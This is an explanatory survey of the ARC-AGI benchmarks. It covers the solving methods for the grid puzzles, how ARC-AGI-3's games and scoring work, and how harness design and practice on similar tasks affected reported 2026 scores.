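The oldest successful method has no neural network. A programmer writes a list of operations on grids, such as "mirror the grid" or "keep only the largest object". For the example pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), the computer then looks for a sequence of operations *p* such that

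$$p(x_i)=y_i\quad\text{for every } i,$$

and applies *p* to the test input. Johan Wind won the 2020 contest in this way, with 142 operations and up to four of them in a row. For the orange L, a suitable sequence would read the colour of the smallest object, delete that object and paint whatever remained.

The method has two limits. There are about 400 million sequences of four operations from a list of 142, and each further step multiplies the number by 142, so the search soon becomes impractical for the longer rules of ARC-AGI-2. A good search avoids much of this work by dropping any sequence that produces a grid it has already reached, but the number left still grows with each step. The second limit is that the search can only combine operations the programmer has supplied. If none of them can pass a colour from one object to another, the search will never solve the orange L.

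Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tried to find out how far this approach goes with modern ideas. Their program, AlexNot, keeps a population of candidate programs, alters them at random and retains the ones that best compress the examples. In the usual formulation of that idea, the best program *p* for the examples *D* is the one that minimises

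$$L(p)+L(D\mid p),$$

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the program and *L*(*D* | *p*) is the length of the corrections needed to turn its output into the right grids. A program that simply stores every output grid makes no errors but is very long. AlexNot solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks in 30 seconds of ordinary processor time each, at a cost of $0.000035. Commercial models still do far better, but the same test had defeated the released o3 almost completely. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the pair reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

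### Training on the puzzle during the test

A language model can print a grid as text, digit by digit, but in 2024 its first guess at an ARC puzzle was usually wrong. The ARChitects, who scored 53.5% that year, therefore kept training the model during the test. Their method, test-time training, turns the few examples of one puzzle into a large set of exercises:

1. Hide the output of one example and treat it as the question, with the remaining examples as the evidence.
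2. Make altered copies of the whole puzzle by rotating it, reflecting it or exchanging its colours.
3. Adjust the model's weights, or a small set of added weights, until it predicts the hidden outputs well.
4. Generate candidate grids for the real test input, following only continuations that the model rates as probable enough.
5. Rate each candidate under several rotations and reflections, and submit the two that do best overall.

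In step 3 the training minimises

$$\sum_{g}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p_W\big(g(y_i)\mid g(D_{-i}),\,g(x_i)\big),$$

where *g* is one of the alterations, *W* the weights, and *D*₋ᵢ the examples without the *i*-th. A puzzle with three examples yields a lot of exercises. Any of the three can be the hidden one, a square has eight orientations, and if black stays fixed the other nine colours can change places in 362,880 ways, which makes about 8.7 million versions. They all carry the same information as the original three examples. What the copies do is stop the model from relying on accidents, such as a particular shade that happened to appear in the corner.

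Step 5 uses the same alterations as a check. A model that has found the rule should assign a high probability to the orange L whether the puzzle is upright or turned on its side, whereas a lucky guess tends to get a high probability in only one orientation.

The teams also prepared their models heavily beforehand. According to NVIDIA, the NVARC team, which won in 2025, did the compute-heavy reasoning offline to produce synthetic puzzles, because long chains of thought would have exceeded the contest's time limit. Nguyen and Trinh report that NVARC trained a model of at most 4 billion weights on 3.26 million altered samples. The trained model then adapted to each puzzle during the test.

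More training did not always help. Nguyen and Trinh took the released NVARC model, which averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks, and trained it further on 1,920 real public tasks, which raised the average to 31.72%. They also built 12,000 artificial rules that all behaved differently and generated nearly 96,000 puzzles from them. No version of the model trained on those puzzles beat the one given further training on the real tasks alone. The artificial puzzles looked unlike ARC's in several ways, such as always having six colours, so the most likely explanation is that the style of the training puzzles matters as well as their number.

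### Long chains of thought

A reasoning model receives the grids of an ARC puzzle as text, proposes a rule in words, tests it on the examples and starts again if the rule fails. Chollet and colleagues found passages in the reasoning where models identified a solution that broke one of the puzzle's constraints, or rechecked a single cell. They regard such a chain of reasoning as a program written in ordinary language.

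On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one) and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Both solved it, so long chains of reasoning are evidently not always necessary. They do help on harder tasks, and the clearest evidence comes from running a single model at different settings. The foundation tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on ARC-AGI-2, and it scored 22.8% at low effort and 42.4% at very high effort. The model's weights were the same at both settings, so the extra 20 points or so came from computation during the test.

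That comparison doesn't show how much of the low-effort score, or of the skill of writing useful chains, came from practice on similar puzzles. Outsiders can at least read the list of operations used in program search, but they can't inspect what the makers of these models supplied beforehand.

### Loops that write and check programs

The examples in an ARC puzzle let a solver test a rule before committing to it, which most real problems don't allow. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o, a model without long reasoning, write many Python programs for each puzzle, and kept those that reproduced every example. Refinement loops also return the errors to the model. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a loop built by the company Poetiq. The loop has a commercial model write code for the puzzle, runs the code, repairs errors, and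 combines several independent runs.

Suppose a model uses the first example of the orange L puzzle to write a program that gives the shape on the left the colour of the shape on the right. The program reproduces that example. On the next one, it prints a single blue cell in the top left corner, where the correct output has a yellow bar. The loop sends this mismatch back to the model and requests a better program. The new version compares sizes instead of positions and passes both examples.

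The rejected program would also have produced the orange L, because the L lies to the left of the orange cell. Wrongly accepting a program affects scores more than wrongly rejecting one. Nguyen and Trinh point out that a program can reproduce every example and still fail on the test input. In their system, though, programs that passed the check were right often enough to make a good second attempt, while answers the model gave only because it had run out of time were rarely right.

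Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at 38 times the cost. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5 for roughly $60 a task. Jeremy Berman's loop evolved rules written in plain English rather than Python, and Eric Pang's system saved useful pieces of code in a library for later puzzles. SOAR trains the model on records of its own searches, which improved open models' results on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52%.

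By late 2026 such methods also worked within the contest limits. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with an open model. Several copies of the model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another process inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Much of the effort went into fitting a 176-billion-weight model onto four small processors, partly by removing some components and storing the rest at three bits per number. Frieder credits the score to many such choices combined rather than to any single one.

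Nguyen and Trinh's results support this. Under contest conditions they raised Qwen3.8-27B from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by making better use of the twelve hours. They limited the length of each chain, gave every test input one long attempt before giving any a second, and had the model write a program to check its answer. Their final score is about what the foundation had measured for the unmodified model without a time limit. A forecaster who saw only the leaderboard might have taken the 17-point gain for an advance in reasoning.

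Critics told Poetiq that its approach was specific to ARC and might not transfer. The company replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was general. Chollet and colleagues agree that the loops they had seen by the end of 2025 were each built for one field, and add that the idea should carry over wherever attempts can be checked.

### Small networks without pre-training

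All the neural systems so far began with a language model that had read a large part of the internet. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has only 7 million weights and has never read a sentence. It works with three quantities: the puzzle *x*, a current answer *y* and a set of working notes *z*, which are just numbers. In each round the network updates the notes several times and then the answer,

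$$z\leftarrow f(x,y,z)\ \ (n\text{ times}),\qquad y\leftarrow f(y,z),$$

for up to 16 rounds. Early errors in *y* can disappear in later rounds. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, got nearly the same results from a small transformer, the kind of network that large language models use, after training it for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It trained on the public training puzzles and the examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers to the test inputs. The network learned a separate list of numbers to represent each puzzle's rule, and all the puzzles shared the rest of the network. Vakde observes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so a network can learn the concepts there and then only has to find the right combination.

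CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, doesn't even use those training puzzles. For each puzzle, it trains a new network, starting from 76,000 random weights, on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, takes one answer from it and discards it. Like AlexNot's search, the training looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, but it gradually adjusts weights instead of trying out programs. For the orange L, a network that represents "copy the big shape in the small one's colour" takes fewer bits than one that stores each output cell by cell. Once the network reproduces the visible grids compactly, the grid it produces for the test input is the answer.

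CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. It had no prior training, so earlier puzzles can't explain its successes. Liao and Gu did build some knowledge into its structure, which treats a rotated or recoloured puzzle the same way as the original. In Chollet's terms, they supplied priors and almost no experience.

Other researchers supplied a different prior, the two-dimensional layout of the grid. When a language model reads a grid row by row, a cell and the one directly below it can be 30 symbols apart, and the model has to learn that they touch. In *ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!* (2025), which received an honourable mention from Chollet and colleagues, Keya Hu and colleagues place each grid on a canvas and train an ordinary image network to turn the input picture into the output picture. They trained the network from scratch on ARC data, without any text,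 and then again on each test puzzle. It scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, which is higher than the ARChitects' 2024 contest score, although on public tasks.

Small networks have kept improving. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. That score would have won the contest comfortably a year earlier.

### Did the puzzles detect reasoning models?

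ARC Prize (2025) claims that its benchmark "pinpointed" the arrival of AI reasoning systems in 2024, and the claim has some merit. Between 2020 and 2024, language models grew enormously and improved on most exams, but their ARC-AGI-1 scores rose only from zero with GPT-3 to about 5% with GPT-4o. A forecaster who watched ARC would have correctly concluded that larger base models were not learning to solve unfamiliar puzzles and that o3 broke with this pattern.

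The timing is less favourable to the claim. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The preview version scored about 45% on a selective American high-school mathematics contest, where GPT-4o had scored about 10%. On ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, the same preview scored 21%, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length. The change therefore appeared in mathematics scores three months before it appeared in ARC scores, and more sharply. Meanwhile, the ARChitects had passed 50% on ARC-AGI-1 without a reasoning model, so a large jump in the score was not enough to identify the cause.

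TRM, one of the small networks, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the 53% scored by the version of o3 that OpenAI released. That version of o3 could also write software and discuss history, while a TRM network trained on ARC can only turn grids into other grids. A score of 45% alone is therefore weak evidence of wider ability. The same score could reasonably count for more when it comes from a general-purpose model, since nobody proposed using ARC to judge the wider ability of purpose-built grid solvers. But this depends on knowing that the developer did not prepare the general model for grids, and OpenAI had trained the o3 preview partly on ARC tasks.

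The harder ARC-AGI-2 did not clearly separate narrow systems from general ones. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for methods of every type, which they interpret as a fundamental weakness in combining several rules. Ratios of percentages are misleading here because scores near 100% have little room to differ. The number of tasks a system solves for each one it misses is a better measure. For Claude Opus 4.6, this number fell about sixfold, from about 13 on ARC-AGI-1 (93%) to 2.2 on ARC-AGI-2 (68.8%). CompressARC also fell sixfold, from one task solved for every 4 missed to one for every 24. Gemini 3 Deep Think fell about fourfold and TRM about ninefold.

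By this measure, the second test was harder than the first by a broadly similar amount for every system. It showed no difference between a frontier model and a network of 76,000 weights that the first test hadn't already shown. The general difficulty of the new puzzles explains the drop in scores about as well as a special weakness in combining rules does.

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues made the more modest claim that reasoning systems had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems for which they had no ready method. The scores support that claim, provided the systems had not practised on puzzles too similar to the hidden ones. They support it at least as well for CompressARC, which certainly had not practised on such puzzles.

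## ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 comes with solved examples, so the solver has all the evidence from the start. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games, and the player has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%. By December one model had scored 100%. Much of the rise came from better models, but some came from changes to the software that controls what a model can remember between moves.

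### How a game works

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in which each cell has one of 16 colours. A move is pressing one of five keys, undoing, or clicking on any cell, and each game allows some or all of these. After each move the game displays the new grid, or a short series of grids if something slides across the screen. Nothing changes while the player is thinking, so fast reactions don't help.

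According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, every game has at least six levels, and the player must finish each one to reach the next. The first level is a tutorial that a player may pass by luck. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. In the public game g50t, which Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *PRO-LONG*, the player can rewind to create a ghost that repeats the player's previous path. Its later levels require several ghosts to reach the right switches at the right time. No text explains this, and the designers also ruled out numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". A model gets a prompt of a few sentences telling it that it is playing a game, should win, and must reply with its next move.

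The foundation wanted the games to require four abilities. Exploration means making moves to learn something. Modelling means turning observations into rules that predict what happens next. Goal-setting means working out what to aim for, and planning and execution means finding moves that lead there and changing course when something unexpected happens. The orange L puzzle required modelling. It didn't require exploration, because the examples already contained the evidence, or goal-setting, because the task was always to fill in the last grid.

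To make sure that players needed these abilities and could not win by luck, the designers ran random players for up to a million moves and aimed to reject any level that such a player would win more than once in 10,000 tries. Tutorials could be easier. For example, random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public games are deliberately easier, and their rules overlap little with those of the hidden games, so scores on different sets aren't interchangeable.

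### How the score works

The score depends on how few moves a player needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. The foundation calls this action efficiency. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for an hour or test a thousand moves in its own simulation without lowering its score.

For level *l*, let *a* be the number of moves the model took and *h* the human baseline. The level score is

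$$S_l=\min\left[\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,\;1.15\right].$$

(The technical report's own formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum, and Fox and colleagues print the version above.) If a game has *n* levels and the model completes the first *k* of them, its score for the game is

$$E=\min\left[\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\;\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right].$$

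Each level's weight equals its number, and a level the model doesn't complete scores zero. The total score is the average over all games.

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 moves and the model takes 40. Its level score is (20/40)² = 0.25. If this is level 4 of a six-level game, it carries 4/21 of the weight and adds 4.8 percentage points to the game score, out of a possible 19. If the model exactly matches the baseline on the other five levels, its game score is 18/21, or 86%. If it beats the baseline by enough to score 1.15 on each of those five, its game score is 98%. If it fails to finish level 6, the first term of the formula limits its game score to 15/21, or 71%, however well it plays the other levels.

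The foundation squares the ratio because half credit for twice the moves seemed too generous. The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that such a steep penalty has no good reason and makes the score informative mainly near human level. Low scores are indeed hard to interpret, because a model that has learned almost nothing can score the same as one that has learned something about every game. A model would average about 0.5% if it cleared only the first level of one game in ten, at human speed. It would also average about 0.5% if it cleared only the first level of every game, in three times the human number of moves.

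To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as humans did on a level. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, since the level would be worth at most 4% by then. But the levels come in order, so a model stopped on level 2 also loses whatever it might have earned on levels 3 to 6.

### What the human baseline stands for

About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt per game and received a fixed fee for the session plus $5 for every game they finished. A game qualified if at least two people completed all of its levels, so the human score of 100% again describes a panel, not a typical person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished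 bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the same kind of records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's number of moves. In April 2026 the foundation replaced it with the median number of moves among players who completed the level. If five people finish a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 45 moves, the baseline rises from 15 to 20. A model that takes 40 moves would have scored 14% under the old rule and gets 25% under the new one.

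The foundation made the change because luck could affect the baseline. In at least one level, an early choice made without any information could put the lowest number of moves out of reach, so a baseline set by one lucky player penalised everyone else. The foundation also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. It estimated the combined effect at about half a percentage point. That was as large as the best model's entire score at the time, though it would be trivial for a system scoring 60%.

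The median covers only players who completed the level. On hard levels, weaker players have already dropped out, so the baseline there reflects fairly capable people.

### Scores from March to December 2026

A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and may use during a test. The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every model. With it, a model has to keep notes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also uses memory features from the model's developer.

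| Date | System | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | semi-private | 0.5% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | semi-private | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | semi-private | 62.7% |
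| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | semi-private | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | semi-private | 49.8% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider Adapter | semi-private | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | semi-private | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | semi-private | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | semi-private | 81.2% |

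The other models in the technical report's March list, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. On 30 June the best verified score was still only 1.5%, according to Karten in *Continual Harness*. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal. NVIDIA reports that its agent system AVO raised the score of another model, Claude Opus 5, from a baseline of 30% to 100%. NVIDIA doesn't name the set of games in its headline, so these two figures shouldn't be grouped with the others.

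Two comparisons in the table each change only one factor. The best score on the semi-private games with the Standard harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, which must be due to the change of model. In September, changing the harness raised one model's score on the same set of games by 37 points. Both effects are large enough that a forecast of "the ARC-AGI-3 score" is meaningless unless it names the harness.

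### Where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong

ARC Prize records every move together with the model's reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff studied 160 recordings of the two models. The models, both from the spring of 2026, had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. The staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding assistants compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three recurring kinds of failure.

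The most common failure was to notice what a move did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by move 4 and the key that poured paint by move 6. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for well-known ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, which is about combining keys, as if it were Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Elsewhere, models mistook what they were playing for Tetris, Frogger or Pong and wasted moves testing rules from those games. This suggests that the foundation succeeded in making its games unfamiliar, since the closest match in the models' training data was misleading.

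The third failure was winning a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves despite acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept acting on the same theory and never recovered. Similarly, a program with the wrong rule would have solved the orange L puzzle. Completing a level is therefore only weak evidence that the player has found the rules.

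The two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle early on a theory and act on it, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any. On ar25, a game about mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect and then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

The study describes the failures better than it explains them. GPT-5.5 doesn't reveal its reasoning in the normal setup, so the analysts had to use separate runs in a mode that draws out explanations. More importantly, they looked at only one harness. On ar25, Opus discovered at move 227 that it could shift the mirror's axis, then turned to imaginary rules about punching holes. This could be poor reasoning, but a player who could no longer remember the thinking behind move 227 would behave the same way.

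### What the official harness discarded

When GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's 7.8% score "scandalous". OpenAI was puzzled by the score because the same model had recently settled a long-open conjecture in mathematics. The company's staff read the logs and found that the model spent a long time on each move and made little progress.

They traced much of this to the harness. After every move, it deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness kept a record of the moves and the short visible notes that went with them, but dropped the oldest part once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 grids, and fewer if its moves set off animations. One level of the public game vc33 takes a person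 about 50 moves, so the start of a level could be dropped from the record before the model reached the end.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and it replaced dropping old messages with compaction, where the model summarizes the conversation when it gets too long and continues from the summary. The model received no extra tools and no hints about the games. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

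OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product. But the foundation later ran a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games and found a gap of 36 points at the same reasoning effort. The effect is therefore not limited to OpenAI's test or to games that the developer could study in advance.

### Harnesses with a full record and code

Other teams went further and let models write and run programs. This changes the task considerably, because only moves in the real game count toward the score. If a model can write a program that behaves like the game, it can test plans there without using moves that count.

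*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema built around this idea. The model first decides what the coloured cells represent, such as a wall or a movable block. It then writes a function that takes the current grid and a move and returns the next grid. A testing tool replays all past moves through the function and reports every wrong prediction. Once the function predicts all past moves correctly, the model uses it to search for a sequence of moves that wins the level. It plays that sequence in the real game and revises the function if anything unexpected happens.

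In g50t, for example, a first version of the function might move the player correctly but leave out the ghosts. The replay would then fail at the first move after a rewind, showing exactly where the rules were incomplete. This check addresses the failure on ka59, where Opus 4.7 kept relying on a theory because it had happened to win. As with the grid puzzles, though, wrong rules can still match everything seen so far.

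With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 98.98% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%. Zeng and colleagues reported these scores themselves. They reran every game that scored below 80 on the first attempt, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result, so the figures are higher than a single attempt would give.

PRO-LONG, the harness by Fox and colleagues, writes each move and the resulting grid to a log file, which the model can search with ordinary commands or with Python. Its instructions are about 30 lines long. Models weren't asked to write a program of the game, but they often wrote simulators anyway. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 wrote functions for how the blocks move, searched through the possible pairs of positions and found routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% on that game in all five runs,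 against an average of 34.2% without the log.

GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with the log and 24.0% as an ordinary coding agent without one, across all the public games with at most 500 moves per game. Fox and colleagues then removed tools to see what the gain depended on. When the model could only read the log, it scored 23.1%. A text search raised this to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and the ability to write files to 41.2%. So GPT-5.5 gained little from a complete record until it could also compute with it. This suggests that forgetting was not the model's only problem, although the log was a raw record of grids, whereas OpenAI preserved the model's private reasoning.

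Results also varied a lot from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.5's score rises from 41.2% to 60.1% when only the best of five attempts at each game is counted. The stronger Fable 5, allowed up to 2,000 moves per game, scored 94.6% with a single attempt and 97.4% with the better of two.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested whether a model needs to be told to build a simulator. It compared four versions of one agent, all of which could run Python. The simplest had to keep only a written description of the game. The others added, one at a time, a requirement to maintain a working program of the game, prompts to simplify it, and tools for checking it against the record. The full version always came first, though sometimes narrowly. GPT-5.5 did better with only the written description than when it also had to maintain a program.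 Switching to a stronger model or allowing more reasoning often mattered more than the choice of version. At its highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level with the written description alone, in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it retained its reasoning. It finished every level when it also had files and code. Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included them, but that would affect all three results, so the differences between them come from the harness.

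### How GPT-6 Astra played

The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
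| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly mattered, and the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. With the Standard harness, the score depended heavily on effort, which makes sense if the model had to reconstruct the game at every move and could do this only by thinking at length. Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, whereas at low effort it thinks briefly in private and the harness discards that thinking. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and nobody has tested this explanation.

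The notes Astra chose to keep were unusually compact. It invented a shorthand for each game, with symbols for objects, coordinates and unfinished plans. In one game, s5i5, it recorded a three-step plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. In another, it used a single line to record the turn number, its position, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing. Earlier models had kept similar notes, but the foundation found Astra's more precise. Such notes preserve a game's rules in very little space, which the Standard harness requires. Astra showed the same ability in a different form when the foundation let it use PRO-LONG. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

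With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected that AI systems might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people. Instead, models either failed to work out a game's rules or, once they had them, played about as efficiently as people. If a model tends to do either very well or very badly on a game, a score of 60% means roughly that it understood 60% of the material, not that it played everything at a mediocre level.

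Astra's lead over people partly reflects the scoring, which counts moves but not the computation behind them. A person can press a key in a fraction of a second and will often try something just to see what happens. The testers' bonus depended on finishing games, not on saving moves, and half of their attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. A model that computes for a long time before each move replaces exploration with computation. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

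The score also can't show how far Astra surpassed the baseline, because a level reaches its maximum score once a player uses about 7% fewer moves than the median tester. A future model that halved Astra's moves again would get the same 100%.

### The 2026 contest

The foundation also ran a contest on the private games. Each entry could run for nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access, so it had to use an open model small enough to fit on that processor. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

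At the end of June the foundation had awarded a first interim prize, also to Tufa Labs, for an agent called The Duck. It ran an open model with 27 billion weights, which played by writing and running short pieces of Python. Tools the team built by hand made the agent worse, and the team attributed its progress to better models and to showing the model the board as an image as well as text. The runners-up showed a model images of the board, asked for its next moves and had it update a short memory of what it had learned. They did not have it write code to play. ARC Prize notes that the third-placed entry did best with all its extra components turned off, and that its author found that scores on the public games predicted the contest results poorly.

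The system Frieder entered scored 75.56% on the contest's running leaderboard, which doesn't decide the prizes. Its agents test guesses about the rules a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, ruled-out guesses, and reusable scripts. The model's weights aren't trained on the test games, so all the learning during a game happens in the model's context and these files.

### What the March scores were evidence of

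After the OpenAI result, one could argue that the early scores were low because the models couldn't remember their earlier reasoning. Sol had the same weights in both of OpenAI's tests, and no one had told it anything about the games, yet its score nearly tripled when it could remember its reasoning. Developers train and deploy these models to build on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests them under conditions they don't otherwise encounter. The foundation correctly stresses that people and models received identical information, but the human testers could remember their ideas. A person who forgot every idea after each key press would probably not have finished many games either. On this view, a score of 0.5% is a lower limit on what the March models could do, and they may have been capable of much more.

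The foundation has a reasonable defence of the minimal harness. Everything a model needs is on the screen, and its visible reply carries over to the next move, so it could write down its theory and plan in every reply and lose nothing that mattered. Deciding what to write down is part of coping with an unfamiliar situation, and an intelligent system shouldn't need outside help with it. Later models coped without that help, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% with the Standard harness. Memory alone doesn't explain the earlier failures, since Sol still scored below the average tester after its reasoning was restored, and mistaking ls20 for Breakout isn't a failure of memory. A common harness also makes models from different developers comparable. On this view, the March scores correctly showed that models lacked a skill, which the September models had acquired.

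The foundation also argued that harnesses mostly measure the ingenuity of the people who design them. Before launch, it asked researchers to build harnesses around three of the games, then tested those harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from the Duke University group that later built PRO-LONG, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that success on games the designers had seen doesn't carry over to games they hadn't. Later results count against this as a general rule, since the contest entries played only private games that their designers had never seen, and the best of them still scored above 70%. But the designers knew the format and built their agents for it, so the contest doesn't show that the same agents would handle other unfamiliar tasks.

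The most useful evidence on the March models comes from Fox and colleagues, who tested Opus 4.6, which was already available when the full set of public games appeared. It scored 42.4% on those games with PRO-LONG, against 0.5% on the semi-private games with the official harness. The public games are easier, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than eightyfold, since Sol's scores on the two sets differed less than twofold under a single harness (13.3% against 7.8%). Most of the gap must come from the log, the code and the larger allowance of moves. Opus 4.6 could evidently work out the rules of many new games when it had a good record and a way to compute with it, though it could hardly begin without them.

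The March scores were therefore good evidence of how models behaved when left to manage their own memory, but only weak evidence that they couldn't reason about new games. Some evidence available at the time could help distinguish the two. On launch day, the company Symbolica reported 36% on the public games using Opus 4.6 and a harness in which one copy of the model directs several others and reads their summaries. The technical report also predicted that the best ideas from such harnesses would be incorporated into the models, as chain-of-thought reasoning had been. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra kept its own compact notes in the minimal harness and scored 62.7%.

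## Practice on similar puzzles and tests with altered problems

The sudden rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in September 2026 could have come from a model getting better at working out unfamiliar rules, or from practice on many similar games. Keeping the test games secret doesn't rule out practice, because a developer can train a model on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. Researchers therefore alter problems and compare a model's scores on the original and altered versions, though a lower score on the altered version can have several causes.

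### How practice can defeat a secret test

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a simple method in which a developer asks a model to invent more tasks like the public ones and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The improved model then repeats the process. According to the report, this can scale to millions of tasks. The method suits grid puzzles well because a short program can define a rule, draw the example grids and check every cell of an answer.

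From the orange L puzzle, the loop might produce others in which the smaller shape takes the larger one's colour, or the shape takes the colour of the nearest of several single cells. Solving a hidden puzzle in which the shape takes the colour of the farthest cell would then require only a small change to a practised rule. Dense coverage means training on so many similar tasks that a nominally new one is close to one already practised.

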